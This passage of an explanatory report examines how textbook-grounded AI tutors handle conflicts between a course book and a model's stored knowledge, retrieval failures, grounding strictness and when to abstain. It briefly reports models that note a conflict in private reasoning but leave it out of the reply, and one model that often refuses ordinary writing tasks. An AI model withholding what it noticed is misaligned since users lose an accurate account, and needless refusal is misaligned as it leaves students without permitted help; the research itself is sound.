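| Multi-hop distant, 708 | Which pump creates the gradient that enables secondary active transport? Sodium-potassium → calcium | 89.7% | 93.6% | 97.5% |
| Multi-hop implicit, 417 | Who discovered the radioactive element commonly found in uranium ores? Marie Curie → Jöns Jacob Berzelius | 63.6% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
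| Distant implicit, 615 | Who discovered the organelle responsible for the process that produces ATP? Albert von Kölliker → Camillo Golgi | 49.4% | 70.4% | 78.9% |
| All questions | | 77.8% | 87.1% | 91.7% |

The models had little trouble with "multi-hop" questions, which need two or more linked facts, even when the questions were "distant", meaning that those facts are far apart in the passage. They struggled with "implicit" questions, which require the model to accept the book's version of one fact and combine it with another from stored knowledge. In the uranium example, the altered book names thorium instead of polonium as the element commonly found in uranium ores. To answer, the model must accept this and recall that Berzelius discovered thorium. The two implicit types make up a third of the questions but account for 260 of GPT-4o's 388 mistakes.

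Explaining a textbook page usually means combining it with background knowledge. A tutor may therefore follow the book when quoting a definition but then, two steps into a worked example, go back to the version it learned in training.

All these models date from 2024, so their scores are best treated as historical. Oddly, GPT-4o did slightly worse on the simplest questions than the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo (92.0% against 92.6%), and GPT-4 did worse than either. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be too confident in their stored knowledge to follow a book that contradicts it.

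### How stored knowledge hid bad search

Those scores are for models that already had the right passage. Zheng and colleagues also tested four complete systems, which had to find the passage first. The systems' accuracy on the questions fell by 22 to 27 percentage points after the researchers altered the books. They attribute the drop mainly to the difficulty models have in combining the book with stored knowledge.

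For some of these systems, the main cause of wrong answers may instead be failure to retrieve the right passage. GPT-4o answers 87.1% of the altered questions correctly when given the right passage, and Ada-002, OpenAI's embedding model, ranks that passage first for 79.2% of them. If the system succeeds only when both steps do, its accuracy should be 0.871 × 0.792, or 69.0%, which is close to the measured 69.65%. This calculation, which is not in the paper, also comes close to the measured accuracy of the other three systems.

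| System | Before alteration | After alteration | Fall, in points | Reading × search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with Ada-002 | 87.5% | 62.6% | 24.9 | 77.8% × 79.2% = 61.6% |
| Llama 3 8B with hybrid search | 88.5% | 66.0% | 22.5 | 77.8% × 84.4% = 65.7% |
| GPT-4o with Ada-002 | 96.6% | 69.7% | 26.9 | 87.1% × 79.2% = 69.0% |
| GPT-4o with hybrid search | 97.1% | 73.7% | 23.4 | 87.1% × 84.4% = 73.5% |

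All four predictions are within about one point of the measured result. They rest on the assumption that each system gave its model only the top passage. Zheng and colleagues don't state how many passages each model received, but the fit is hard to explain otherwise. If GPT-4o had received Ada-002's top five passages, which included the right one 95.4% of the time, the prediction would be about 83%.

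Before the alteration, GPT-4o with Ada-002 scored 96.6%, even though the search had put the wrong passage first for about a fifth of the questions. Even if the model answered every question correctly when the right passage came first, it must also have answered more than 80% of the others correctly. Most of those answers presumably came from stored knowledge. After the alteration, stored knowledge still produced the original answers, but these no longer counted as correct, so the search failures showed up in the scores.

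For GPT-4o with Ada-002, about 20 of the 30 points of error after the alteration came from failed searches and 10 from misreading the right passage. For Llama 3 8B with the same search, the split was closer to even. So Zheng and colleagues' explanation accounts for much of Llama's error, but most of GPT-4o's came from failed searches.

Buyers who test a tutor only on ordinary questions, where the book and the model agree, can miss failures in its search. A tutor can score 97% on such questions while its search fails one time in five. The failures would show up mostly where the book differs from common knowledge, which is where the school most needs the tutor to use the book. A developer should therefore score the search separately, or alter some passages and see whether the answers change.

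Jain, Cui and Chen provide some support for this reading. In their second case study, they ran GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, on the same altered books with three amounts of text to search: the passage containing the answer, thirty passages around it, or the full textbook. They told the model that the source was "AUTHORITATIVE and CORRECT" and instructed it to always trust the source over its training. With one passage or thirty, vector search and both kinds of graph search reached high accuracy. Clear differences appeared only when the systems searched whole books. GraphRAG Local did best on the three longest books, of 146,000 to 258,000 words, while vector search matched or slightly beat it on the two shorter ones.

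The instruction may have contributed to the high scores, but Jain, Cui and Chen didn't test without it, so the size of its effect is unknown. They also found that GraphRAG's built-in prompts sometimes included sentences inviting the model to add real-world knowledge from outside the source, and they had to remove those sentences. A school that installs ready-made software could easily miss them.

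An answer that matches the book can come from the page or from memory, and there is a way to measure which. Barak Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the right answer. Its uncertainty S is minus the average logarithm of the probability of each token in that answer. The score is

(S without the passage − S with the passage) / S without the passage,

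cut off at 0 and 1. Take an answer of one token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1 without the passage and 0.8 with it, S falls from 2.30 to 0.22 and the score is 0.90. If the probability was already 0.8 and stays there, the score is 0, although the model is just as likely to be right. The second case is the one that fooled the tests of complete systems. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

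### What decides which side the model takes

The prompt's instructions can affect the answer more than anything else. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models questions about facts, such as who directed a film, together with a sentence that stated a wrong answer. The table shows the share of answers that followed the wrong sentence. In the first column, the sentence came before the question. In the second, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. The last two columns come from a smaller test of 100 questions, in which the prompt told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

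| Model | Sentence first | After answering | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The second column is relevant to tutors that search the textbook only after answering, for instance because the student objects. The model is then more likely to stick to its own version, so it seems safer to search before the first reply.

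A model's resistance also depends on how well known the fact is. After GPT-5.5 had already given an answer, it switched to the wrong sentence for 95% of the most obscure subjects but only 71% of the most famous, judged by visits to their Wikipedia pages. School courses cover many famous facts, so when a textbook contradicts one, a model may resist more than these averages suggest.

The 100% column is not a guarantee. Without any document, the models answered 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the wrong sentences did not contradict a correct answer the model already knew. Each wrong sentence was also a single, unqualified statement, and some were absurd, such as the claim that the American politician Rand Paul's father was an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE.

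In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used a stricter definition of conflict. They tested each model only on beliefs it expressed consistently across several wordings of a question. They then gave it a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly, and varied the task. The models could easily copy a sentence from the passage whether or not it matched their beliefs. But when they had to answer only from the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted their beliefs. The newest, GPT-5.2, scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its belief than when the passage agreed with it, despite instructions to ignore its own beliefs.

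Some of those passages were more far-fetched than anything in a textbook. One said a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible passages caused the opposite error. When the task was to ignore the passage and answer from stored knowledge, GPT-5.2 got 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and only 33.7% with a plausible one. So the same model can rely on stored knowledge when it should follow the text, and can also make the reverse mistake. Instructions strongly affect which source it uses, but don't fully determine it.

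Larger models don't necessarily follow a source more closely. A study by Or replaced the right answer in a passage with a made-up name and asked models for a very short answer based on the text. He calls it "prior dominance" when a model overrides the passage. By his measure, this happened in 47.1% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 42.5% for the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters), and about 33% to 35% for the two smaller Qwen models. The measure is loose because it counts an answer as a success when its average probability per token is above 5%, so a model could give the passage's answer a much higher probability and still seem to have overridden it. Large models may also be better at noticing that a name is fake, and the models tested are old. His results are therefore a weak reason to prefer a small model, but they are a reason to test a large one before trusting it with a textbook.

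Models do better when their own answer is wrong and a real document has the right one, which is the problem schools mostly hope a textbook will fix. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected questions that models got wrong without help, then supplied a genuine text with the right answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the text said cholera. Across six datasets, the models in the main experiment kept their old answer at most 6.2% of the time, but only about 77% of the new answers were right. In most of the other cases, the model replaced its old answer with a different wrong one.

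Kortukov and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer appeared somewhere in the text. This could cause problems with textbooks, which often describe a common misconception or an abandoned theory before explaining what replaced it. For example, a page might open with "many people think that heavier objects fall faster." The models they tested are several generations old, but the effect would be easy to test on a current one.

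### What prompting, decoding and training can do

Developers can push a model towards the book at three points: in the prompt, while it picks each token, or in training.

The easiest way to make a model follow the textbook is to change the prompt. Zheng and colleagues asked models to find the relevant sentence in the passage before reasoning about the answer, which raised accuracy on the altered questions from 80.4% to 87.1% for GPT-4o and from 73.9% to 81.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sun and colleagues found that models followed the passage more when the prompt also explained why the passage was right and the model's belief wrong. Repeating the passage until the text was equally long worked about as well or better, and it harmed performance less on tasks that called for stored knowledge. However, the mistakes that remained leaned towards whichever answer appeared most often. If three of a tutor's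 eight passages repeat the same outdated figure and one corrects it, the tutor may still give the outdated figure.

Decoding methods change the probabilities of the next token as the model writes. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes one called CK-PLUG, which detects a conflict from the change in the model's confidence and then adjusts the probabilities of the affected tokens. A developer can set how strongly the model favours the text or its stored knowledge. These methods add computation, and developers using a model through a commercial service usually can't alter its token probabilities this way.

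Training can give a model a lasting preference for the textbook, but much of this research aims to make models follow retrieved text *less*, because many systems search the open web, where the text may be false or malicious. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* trains models for that situation with a method called Knowledgeable-R1.

1. The model writes several answers to a question without a passage and several with one. The program rewards those that match the reference answer.
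2. The program takes the answers written without the passage and works out how likely the model would be to write them with the passage present.
3. It compares the rewards of both groups. If an answer from stored knowledge earned more than the average, training makes the model more likely to give it despite the passage.
4. If such an answer earned less than the average, the program usually applies only part of the penalty. Otherwise the model would soon learn to copy the passage every time, since retrieved text is normally helpful.

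On one set of questions with deliberately false passages, ordinary prompting with the passage got 8.1% right, while asking the question with no passage got 25.8%. The trained model got 37.3% with the passage. Training did not lower accuracy when the passages were accurate.

This is a real improvement for web search, but it may be a step backwards for a textbook tutor. As in KnowShiftQA, the test uses passages that contradict something true, but Knowledgeable-R1 earns credit for the true answer, whereas Zheng and colleagues give credit for the book's. A company that makes its model more resistant to bad web pages could also make it more likely to overrule a textbook, and the school's only warning would be a change in the tutor's answers. It would be sensible to repeat a few altered-passage tests after every model update.

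Models that grade other models also tend to put their own judgment ahead of the supplied text. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marking of 50 answers with people's marking, and GPT-4o agreed with the people less than they agreed with each other. It rejected one answer that followed the supplied text, because the text's dental advice was dangerous. A model grading an AI tutor might likewise mark it down for teaching a simplified rule from the textbook.

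### When the book is wrong

So far, a "better" answer has mostly meant one closer to the textbook. Zheng and colleagues defend this standard for schools, where the textbook is the official authority. They accept that a model might seem honest when it keeps to the truth instead of the book, but argue that if it was told to use the book, it has failed to follow its instructions. This is a reasonable way to mark a test, but it is less convincing as a rule for a tutor whose textbook contains a mistake.

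A tutor that disagrees with the book can follow it, correct it, give both versions with labels, or send the student to the teacher. The drawbacks of each choice depend a lot on whether the page contains an error or a simplification. The examples below are a misprint that puts the lowest point of y = x² − 6x + 11 at (3, −2) instead of (3, 2), and the simplified rule that the third electron shell holds eight electrons.

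| What the tutor does | The page has a misprint | The page simplifies |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the book | The student loses marks in the exam and goes on believing something false | The student gets the marks, but may have to unlearn the rule later |
| Corrects the book | The student gets the marks, provided the tutor is right | The student learns something true that may lead to a wrong exam answer |
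| Gives both, with labels | The student can check the page and get the marks | The student gets the marks and a warning, at the price of a longer explanation |
| Refers to the teacher | The student gets a reliable answer, perhaps days later | The student waits for help with something that was never wrong |

There are good reasons for a tutor to follow the book, despite the occasional misprint. Everyone in the class has the same text, and the teacher builds the next lesson on it. Following the book also protects students from the tutor's own mistakes. Suppose the book is wrong about one statement in a thousand and the model about one in a hundred, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The book is then right and the model wrong in about 1% of cases (0.999 × 0.01), and the reverse happens in about 0.1% (0.001 × 0.99). When the two disagree, the book is right about ten times out of eleven. These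 rates are invented, and a current model may do much better on school topics, while a badly scanned book may do much worse. But a tutor that corrects the book whenever they differ improves accuracy only if it is more accurate than the book.

A correction can do harm even when it is true. Potassium has 19 electrons, and the answer expected at school is 2, 8, 8, 1. If a tutor says that the third shell holds 18, a student may reasonably put the last nine electrons there and write 2, 8, 9, which is wrong at every level of chemistry. Explaining why requires ideas about energy levels that the class won't study for years. Saying "for the first twenty elements, treat the third shell as full at eight" gives the student the right exam answer and is consistent with scandium, the twenty-first element, whose third shell holds nine.

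The case for correcting the textbook is much stronger when the error is plain. Examiners work from a mark scheme, which won't contain the textbook's misprint. In mathematics, the tutor can often check the answer instead of choosing between the textbook and its own memory. For example, putting x = 3 into the original expression shows that the value is 2, not −2. A program can check many calculations in physics and chemistry the same way, but it can't check the date of a treaty.

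Giving both versions seems a natural compromise, especially for changed facts and regional conventions. "Your book says China, which was true until 2023" is short and gives the student both the current answer and the exam answer, if the exam still follows the old book. Longer disagreements are harder to handle this way, because a struggling student who asked one question now has two answers to remember and might reproduce the wrong one.

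Current models don't reliably tell the user that a document conflicts with what they know unless someone makes them. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could answer without help. For each question, another model expanded a wrong answer into a convincing document. With multiple-choice questions, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of their responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models in the test often noted the problem in their private reasoning but left it out of the reply.

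When Luo and colleagues tested models on realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least believable claims but only about a quarter of the most believable. Students most need warnings about the believable ones, since they can spot a ridiculous statement without help. The models also distinguished less clearly between the document's statements and their own when the document was more formal, and textbooks are very formal.

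GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Sonnet 5 more often refused. A refusal may be right for a health leaflet but would leave a student stuck on homework. Luo and colleagues gave the models no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so a tutor told to report every disagreement might do considerably better. But Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it would still miss many disagreements. GPT-5.2 scored about 60 out of 100 when it was given two passages with plausible but conflicting answers and expected to present both.

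The best policy seems to depend on the kind of conflict. The tutor should teach simplifications and local conventions as the book presents them, with a short note where they have limits. It should check calculations and correct any that are wrong. For other apparent errors, it should give the book's statement, say that other sources disagree, and tell the teacher. Sorting conflicts into these groups is the hard part, and none of these studies tests whether a model can tell a deliberate simplification from a mistake.

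Teachers can settle many of these disagreements before the course starts. A developer could have the model answer a few hundred questions without the textbook, then again with the relevant passages, and list the questions where the answers differ. Kortukov and colleagues used much the same procedure to find conflicts. The list would include misprints, scanning faults, old figures, simplifications and mistakes by the model. A teacher who knows the exam could review it in an afternoon or so and add notes where needed, which the tutor would receive with the passages. This procedure won't find errors that the model shares with the book, or conflicts that none of the questions touch.

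## How strictly the tutor should keep to the book

Even when the book and the model agree, the book may not cover everything the student wants to know. The developer then has to decide how much the tutor may add.

### Five degrees of strictness

Suppose a science textbook says, "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. Higher up, the air pressure is lower, and water boils at a lower temperature." A student asks at what temperature water boils on top of Mount Everest. The answer is about 70 °C, but the book doesn't give that figure, so the tutor's reply depends on its instructions.

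| Degree | Instruction to the model | What the student gets | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote only | Copy sentences from the passages | The book's two sentences | No help if the student has already read them and didn't understand |
| Paraphrase only | Restate the passages simply and add nothing | "Below 100 °C, because the air pressure is lower. Your book doesn't give the figure." | Rewording can lose a condition, and there are no new examples |
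| Explain freely within the book's content | Explain in any way, using only the book's facts and methods | The same answer, with a reminder of the chapter on air pressure and a question about cooking pasta in the mountains | The limit is vague, since the pasta isn't in the book either |
| Add labelled outside knowledge | Explain as above, and mark anything added | The same explanation, then "Not in your book: about 70 °C" | Nobody has checked the addition, and the label may be wrong |
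| Answer anything | Help as well as possible | "About 70 °C", perhaps with a formula from a university course | The student can't tell which parts belong to the course |

A tutor that only quotes the textbook may still answer questions the book doesn't cover. Levonian and colleagues wrote a quote-only prompt that told the model to repeat the most relevant paragraph of the textbook in full. If no paragraph seemed relevant, the model had to "take a deep breath and output the most relevant" one. A developer can allow refusals instead. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a method that restricts which evidence a model can extract from its sources, along with an instruction to output "No answer" when the evidence is missing. The restriction made almost no difference to how well models recognised unanswerable questions. When the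 open model Llama 3.1 was given several passages, its accuracy was 83.2% both with and without the restriction.

An answer can also quote the course exactly and still explain it wrongly, so checking the quotations may not catch the error. Shapiro and Lindemann tried a version of CourseChat in which the model had to list exact quotations from the course before its answer. A program checked the quotations, and if a draft failed, the program replaced it with a fixed message about missing evidence. Nine of the twelve test answers passed, including one that presented a qualified benefit of holding cash as a guarantee. The program withheld the other three, although the evidence did cover the question that one of them answered. Twelve cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

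Letting the tutor explain freely raises the problem of invented examples. When a student asks to see net present value "with numbers", the tutor usually has to make them up. Shapiro and Lindemann also tested a classifier that checks whether a source supports a statement. It labelled a hypothetical teaching example "neutral", meaning neither supported nor contradicted. A filter that deleted every unsupported sentence would therefore delete good teaching examples. Shapiro and Lindemann conclude that a tutor has to keep its invented values visibly separate from the facts it attributes to the course.

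### An experiment with stricter and looser prompts

Levonian and colleagues ran the best-known test of how strictly a tutor should keep to its textbook. They worked with the makers of Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor for middle-school students in four African countries. They took a random sample of 554 posts from the discussion boards of Math Nation, an online mathematics platform, and kept 51 questions about facts and concepts in prealgebra, algebra and geometry, such as "what is monomial" and "How do I multiply fractions???????" Most of the posts they excluded asked for help with a procedure.

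GPT-3.5 answered each question under three prompts, all of which told it to be an encouraging tutor for a 13-year-old in Ghana. The first prompt included no textbook. The other two were the gentle and strict prompts described earlier. The gentle one let the model borrow from the best-matching textbook section only where relevant, and the strict one told it to use the section. The paper gives two wordings of the strict prompt. The one in the appendix, "Use examples and language from the section below to format your response", differs from the gentle prompt mainly in omitting the relevance condition. The researchers also ran the quote-only prompt, but only for the automatic measurements.

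Three measures were used to score how closely an answer follows the book. K-F1++ counts shared words and ignores meaning. BERTScore compares vectors for the words, so a synonym can count as a match. BLEURT uses a model trained on human ratings to compare whole texts. Scores rose as the prompts became stricter, so the wording of a prompt controls how closely the answer follows the book.

Nine educators and designers of educational technology then ranked the three answers to each question, giving 144 rankings. They preferred the answers from the gentle prompt. Answers from the strict prompt did no better than those produced without the textbook, although the raters judged the strict prompt's answers the most grounded.

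The data don't support the obvious explanation, that the gentle prompt let the model ignore unhelpful sections while the strict prompt forced it to use them. Three of the researchers rated the sections for relevance, and on average only a third contained even a partial answer to the student's question. But relevance didn't predict which answers people preferred, and where they ranked the gentle answer above the strict one, the section was if anything slightly more relevant. The raters also didn't find the gentle answers significantly more grounded than those written without the book. So the textbook seems to have improved the answers in some way that nobody measured, or the result is partly due to chance. There were only nine raters, and they often disagreed about groundedness (their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

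The survey also didn't measure the main advantage of strict answers, which is that they use the course's methods and terms. Raters were asked to consider whether an answer addressed the question and was factually correct. None of the raters were students, and the study didn't measure learning. It is decent evidence that a strict prompt can produce worse explanations, but it doesn't show how strict prompts affect exam results.

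In a 2024 version of the paper, Henkel, Levonian and colleagues give a reason from teaching to expect the same result. A student's question often reveals a gap in what they learned earlier, and a teacher who just repeats the textbook word for word is unlikely to fill it.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. A current model would probably follow the strict prompt less clumsily, which might narrow the gap. Later research has mostly examined other questions, such as whether students trust restricted tutors and how well newer models identify questions they should refuse.

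### Trust and frustration

NeuroBot TA is a tutor that Thomas Thesen and Soo Hwan Park built for a neuroscience and neurology course at Dartmouth's medical school. It answers only what it can support from textbooks, lecture slides and clinical guidelines that the course staff selected. Thesen and Park followed 190 students in the 2023 and 2024 classes. According to Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows*, the students "overwhelmingly" trusted NeuroBot TA's curated knowledge more than general chatbots.

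The figures in the same article are more modest. Of the 143 students who completed the final survey, more than a quarter mentioned trust and reliability in their comments, and nearly half thought the tutor was a useful study aid. Students who brought up trust unprompted probably meant it, but we don't know what the rest thought.

In *A Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Teaching Assistant for Personalized Self-Directed Learning*, Thesen (2026) reports 360 conversations, fewer than two per student, with about eight messages each. Use rose sharply before exams. Students complained of "limited scope" because the tutor couldn't answer questions beyond the course materials. Thesen treats this as a basic trade-off, since the limits that build trust also make the tutor less useful. The Dartmouth article adds that frustrated students may turn to larger chatbots with less quality control. A strict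 tutor would then protect them only on the questions it answers.

A very small study at Bristol Medical School found similar results on trust. Athavale, Cresswell and Huffman (2026), in *Medical Students' Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models*, encouraged 284 students to use NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. Only nine students took part in the research. The two who were interviewed found the tool more reliable than ordinary chatbots, mainly because they could see and choose its sources. Of the seven who answered the survey, four rated it reliable and three were neutral, but two of those three had rarely or never used it.

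There is equally little evidence of what teachers think about restriction. For *Faculty Perspectives on the Potential of RAG in Computer Science Higher Education*, Dakshit (2024) built assistants for five computer science lecturers at the University of Texas at Tyler, each based on the lecturer's own slides and teaching materials. Four of the five saw potential in the system as a teaching assistant. Only one, who taught a graduate course, asked for general knowledge to be added, and this lecturer would not use the assistant without changes. Another wanted more textbooks and other instructors' slides, plus a way for students to email doubtful answers to the lecturer. Adding either general knowledge or more textbooks would let the tutor answer more questions, but textbooks seem the better thing to try first because every answer can still rest on a source that a teacher chose.

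### Judging whether the passages are enough

A tutor with any limit on what it may answer must sometimes decline, which researchers call abstention. To do this well, it must judge whether the passages it has from the book are enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain the information needed for a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. For example, a page that misprints the lowest point of a curve as (3, −2) is sufficient for a question about that point. A system can therefore apply the definition without knowing the right answer. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are not sufficient.

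Many tutors use a simpler rule and refuse to answer when the best passage's similarity to the question is below a set threshold. But similarity measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, and such a passage may not contain the answer. The boiling passage shares most of its subject with the Everest question but doesn't answer it. If another student asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, the passage explains most of the reason but shares few words with the question. A tutor using a similarity threshold could easily try to answer the first question and refuse the second.

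Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, show how misleading an easy test of this can be. Counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage ranked answerable questions above unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. When people had written the unanswerable questions specifically about the passage, the figure fell to 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who tests a biology tutor by asking about football will conclude that its threshold works, even though students are more likely to ask about biology that the book leaves out.

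More advanced scores have the same weakness. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports how often a score ranks an answerable question above an unanswerable one on the same topic. Embedding similarity scored 0.69 and a reranker 0.63, while a model trained to find answers in text, or to report that there are none, scored 0.86. On a second set of questions, the reranker came first with 0.83 and the answer-finding model last with 0.70. Each of those two models did best on the kind of data it had been trained on. A threshold that works on one set of questions may therefore fail on another, so a school would need to set its own, using both questions that its course covers and questions that it doesn't.

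CourseChat's search can miss material that the course does cover. Teachers can set a minimum relevance score, which students may raise but not lower. In a test of 400 turns of conversation across five courses, the search found no acceptable passage 93 times. Twelve of these were deliberate, because the student had asked about a locked module, and fifteen were follow-ups to quiz questions. The other 66 involved 24 topics. Shapiro and Lindemann searched for these topics in cleaner wording and found evidence for 19 of them, so the main problem was the students' phrasing. Adding words from the student's own question to the search found acceptable passages for 11 of the 24 original questions, without lowering the minimum score.

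### Two kinds of error

A tutor can err by answering a question its passages don't cover or by refusing one they do. Giving it passages makes the first mistake more likely. Joren and colleagues tested two models from 2024 and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 18.6% when it had them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is appropriate, since the documents answered some of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.

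Chen, Hua and Xiao measured both errors in twelve open models. They gave each model 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones, and told it to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. The table shows seven of the twelve.

| Model | Answered without enough evidence | Refused despite enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
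| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

Models that refuse more often tend to do so on both kinds of question. But caution doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because Phi-4 made both errors less often than Qwen3-14B. These are small and medium-sized models, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest commercial ones. They matter for schools that keep student data on their own machines, as CourseChat does with an eight-billion-parameter model.

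Larger models had trouble too, at least until recently. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on questions with flawed source material. When the questions involved multiple documents, even leading models handled fewer than half correctly. Some were too confident and others too cautious. Neither a larger model nor longer reasoning helped, though the researchers think training could.

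More recently, Chen, Hua and Xiao asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna directly whether the passages were sufficient. They tested it on pairs in which one set of passages was sufficient and the other wasn't, with half a point for giving both sets the same verdict. It scored 0.784, which means roughly one verdict in five was wrong. Most of the lost points came from pairs where it gave both sets the same verdict, and it seldom got a pair backwards.

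The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026), an older model, GPT-4o-mini, refused to answer 12.66% of the time when its documents were irrelevant and it was given GraphRAG's default prompt. The best set-up, whose prompt drew attention to whether the documents were credible and adequate, reached 42.66%, which is still poor.

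Better search can reduce both errors at once. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compares several search methods on 51 questions about a document, five of which can't be answered from it. With embedding search, the system answered four of those five and refused 11 questions that it should have answered. With plain text matching, it refused all five and none of the others, although nine of its answers lacked support. Five unanswerable questions is a tiny sample, but it makes sense that a model given the wrong page will sometimes guess and sometimes refuse.

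### When to answer and when to refuse

How cautious the tutor should be depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a right answer be worth b, a wrong one cost c, and a refusal be worth 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected value of answering is

pb − (1 − p)c.

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(b + c). Suppose a convincing wrong explanation does four times as much harm as a right one does good, so that c = 4b. The threshold is then 4b/5b, or 80%. If the tutor has a 90% chance of being right about Everest, answering is worth 0.9b − 0.1 × 4b = 0.5b, and it should answer. At 70%, answering is worth 0.7b − 0.3 × 4b = −0.5b, and it should refuse.

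A refusal is rarely worth exactly nothing, though. If the student gives up or goes to an unrestricted chatbot, the refusal does some harm, r, and the threshold falls to (c − r)/(b + c). With c = 4b and r = b, that is 60%. If the refusal instead sends the student to a helpful page worth half as much as a right answer, the threshold rises to 90%, so the tutor can reasonably refuse more often.

The formula needs a real probability, and a similarity score is not one. CourseChat's interface presents its relevance score as a measure of how well the passage matches the question, not as the chance that the explanation is correct. Joren and colleagues estimated the risk of a wrong answer from whether a second model judged the passages sufficient and how confident the answering model was. They fitted a simple statistical model to these two signals and had the system decline to answer when the score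 fell below a cutoff, which a developer can adjust. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model.

Models got 35% to 62% of questions right even when the passages were insufficient, mostly from stored knowledge, so the researchers didn't simply have them refuse all such questions. These answers are worth keeping in a general assistant, but a tutor that promises to keep to the book shouldn't give answers that come from elsewhere, even correct ones. A threshold on correctness alone would let them through, so the tutor also needs a separate check that the passages are sufficient to answer the question.

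Chen, Hua and Xiao built a check of this kind, called RINSE, that runs before the model writes anything. It combines three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model that reads the passages together treats them as sufficient. It scored 0.837 on the test where GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784. With RINSE in place, the twelve open models answered an average of 51.1% of the insufficient-evidence questions, down from 63.6%. But they also answered fewer of the properly covered questions, 78.3% instead of 86.1%.

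The formula shows when the check is worthwhile, if we assume for simplicity that every unsupported answer is wrong and every supported one is right. With c = 4b, more than about one question in seven has to fall outside the book. If a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good, that share has to be above 38%. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) The real thresholds are probably higher, because many unsupported answers are right. To choose a sensible setting, a school needs to know roughly how often its students ask about things the book doesn't cover.

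### Outside knowledge and how to label it

The strongest reason to allow outside knowledge is that textbooks assume earlier learning. A student who can't follow the algebra chapter may have forgotten how to multiply fractions, and the algebra book won't explain it. For two-thirds of the questions in the study by Levonian and colleagues, the best-matching section didn't contain even a partial answer. A very strict tutor would have had to turn most of those students away. (Their book covered prealgebra, while some of the questions came from algebra and geometry boards, so a better-matched book would do better.)

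The tutor may also need to go beyond the book to find a good analogy, since repeating an explanation that didn't work probably won't help. A student who asks the Everest question has understood the passage and is curious to go further. Most teachers would be glad to see that, and answering "That is not in your course materials" would discourage it.

But when the tutor adds material from outside the book, nobody at the school has checked it, and the student can't look it up in the book. Even a correct addition can do harm, as when a tutor uses derivatives to find the lowest point of a curve for a student who is learning to complete the square. If the tutor can draw on any source, the teacher also no longer knows what the class has been told.

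These arguments concern different kinds of outside knowledge, so they don't seem to need a single rule. A school can cover prerequisites by adding earlier years' textbooks to the source collection, so that the explanation of fractions also comes from a checked source. The tutor can use analogies and made-up numbers if it presents them as such and says where a comparison stops working. For example, if it compares electric current to water in a pipe, it can explain that current doesn't pour out of a cut wire. A short fact, labelled as coming from outside the book, is usually enough for a curious student. The case for strictness is clearest with methods from later courses. The tutor can mention that a quicker method exists and that the student will learn it later, without using it.

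All this depends on the labels being right. Some are easy to produce, because ordinary program code can record which search returned the passage. For example, when a student is restricted to one module and the search finds nothing there, CourseChat may use material from the rest of the same course, and it reports that it has done so. If it finds nothing there either, it reports that the evidence is missing.

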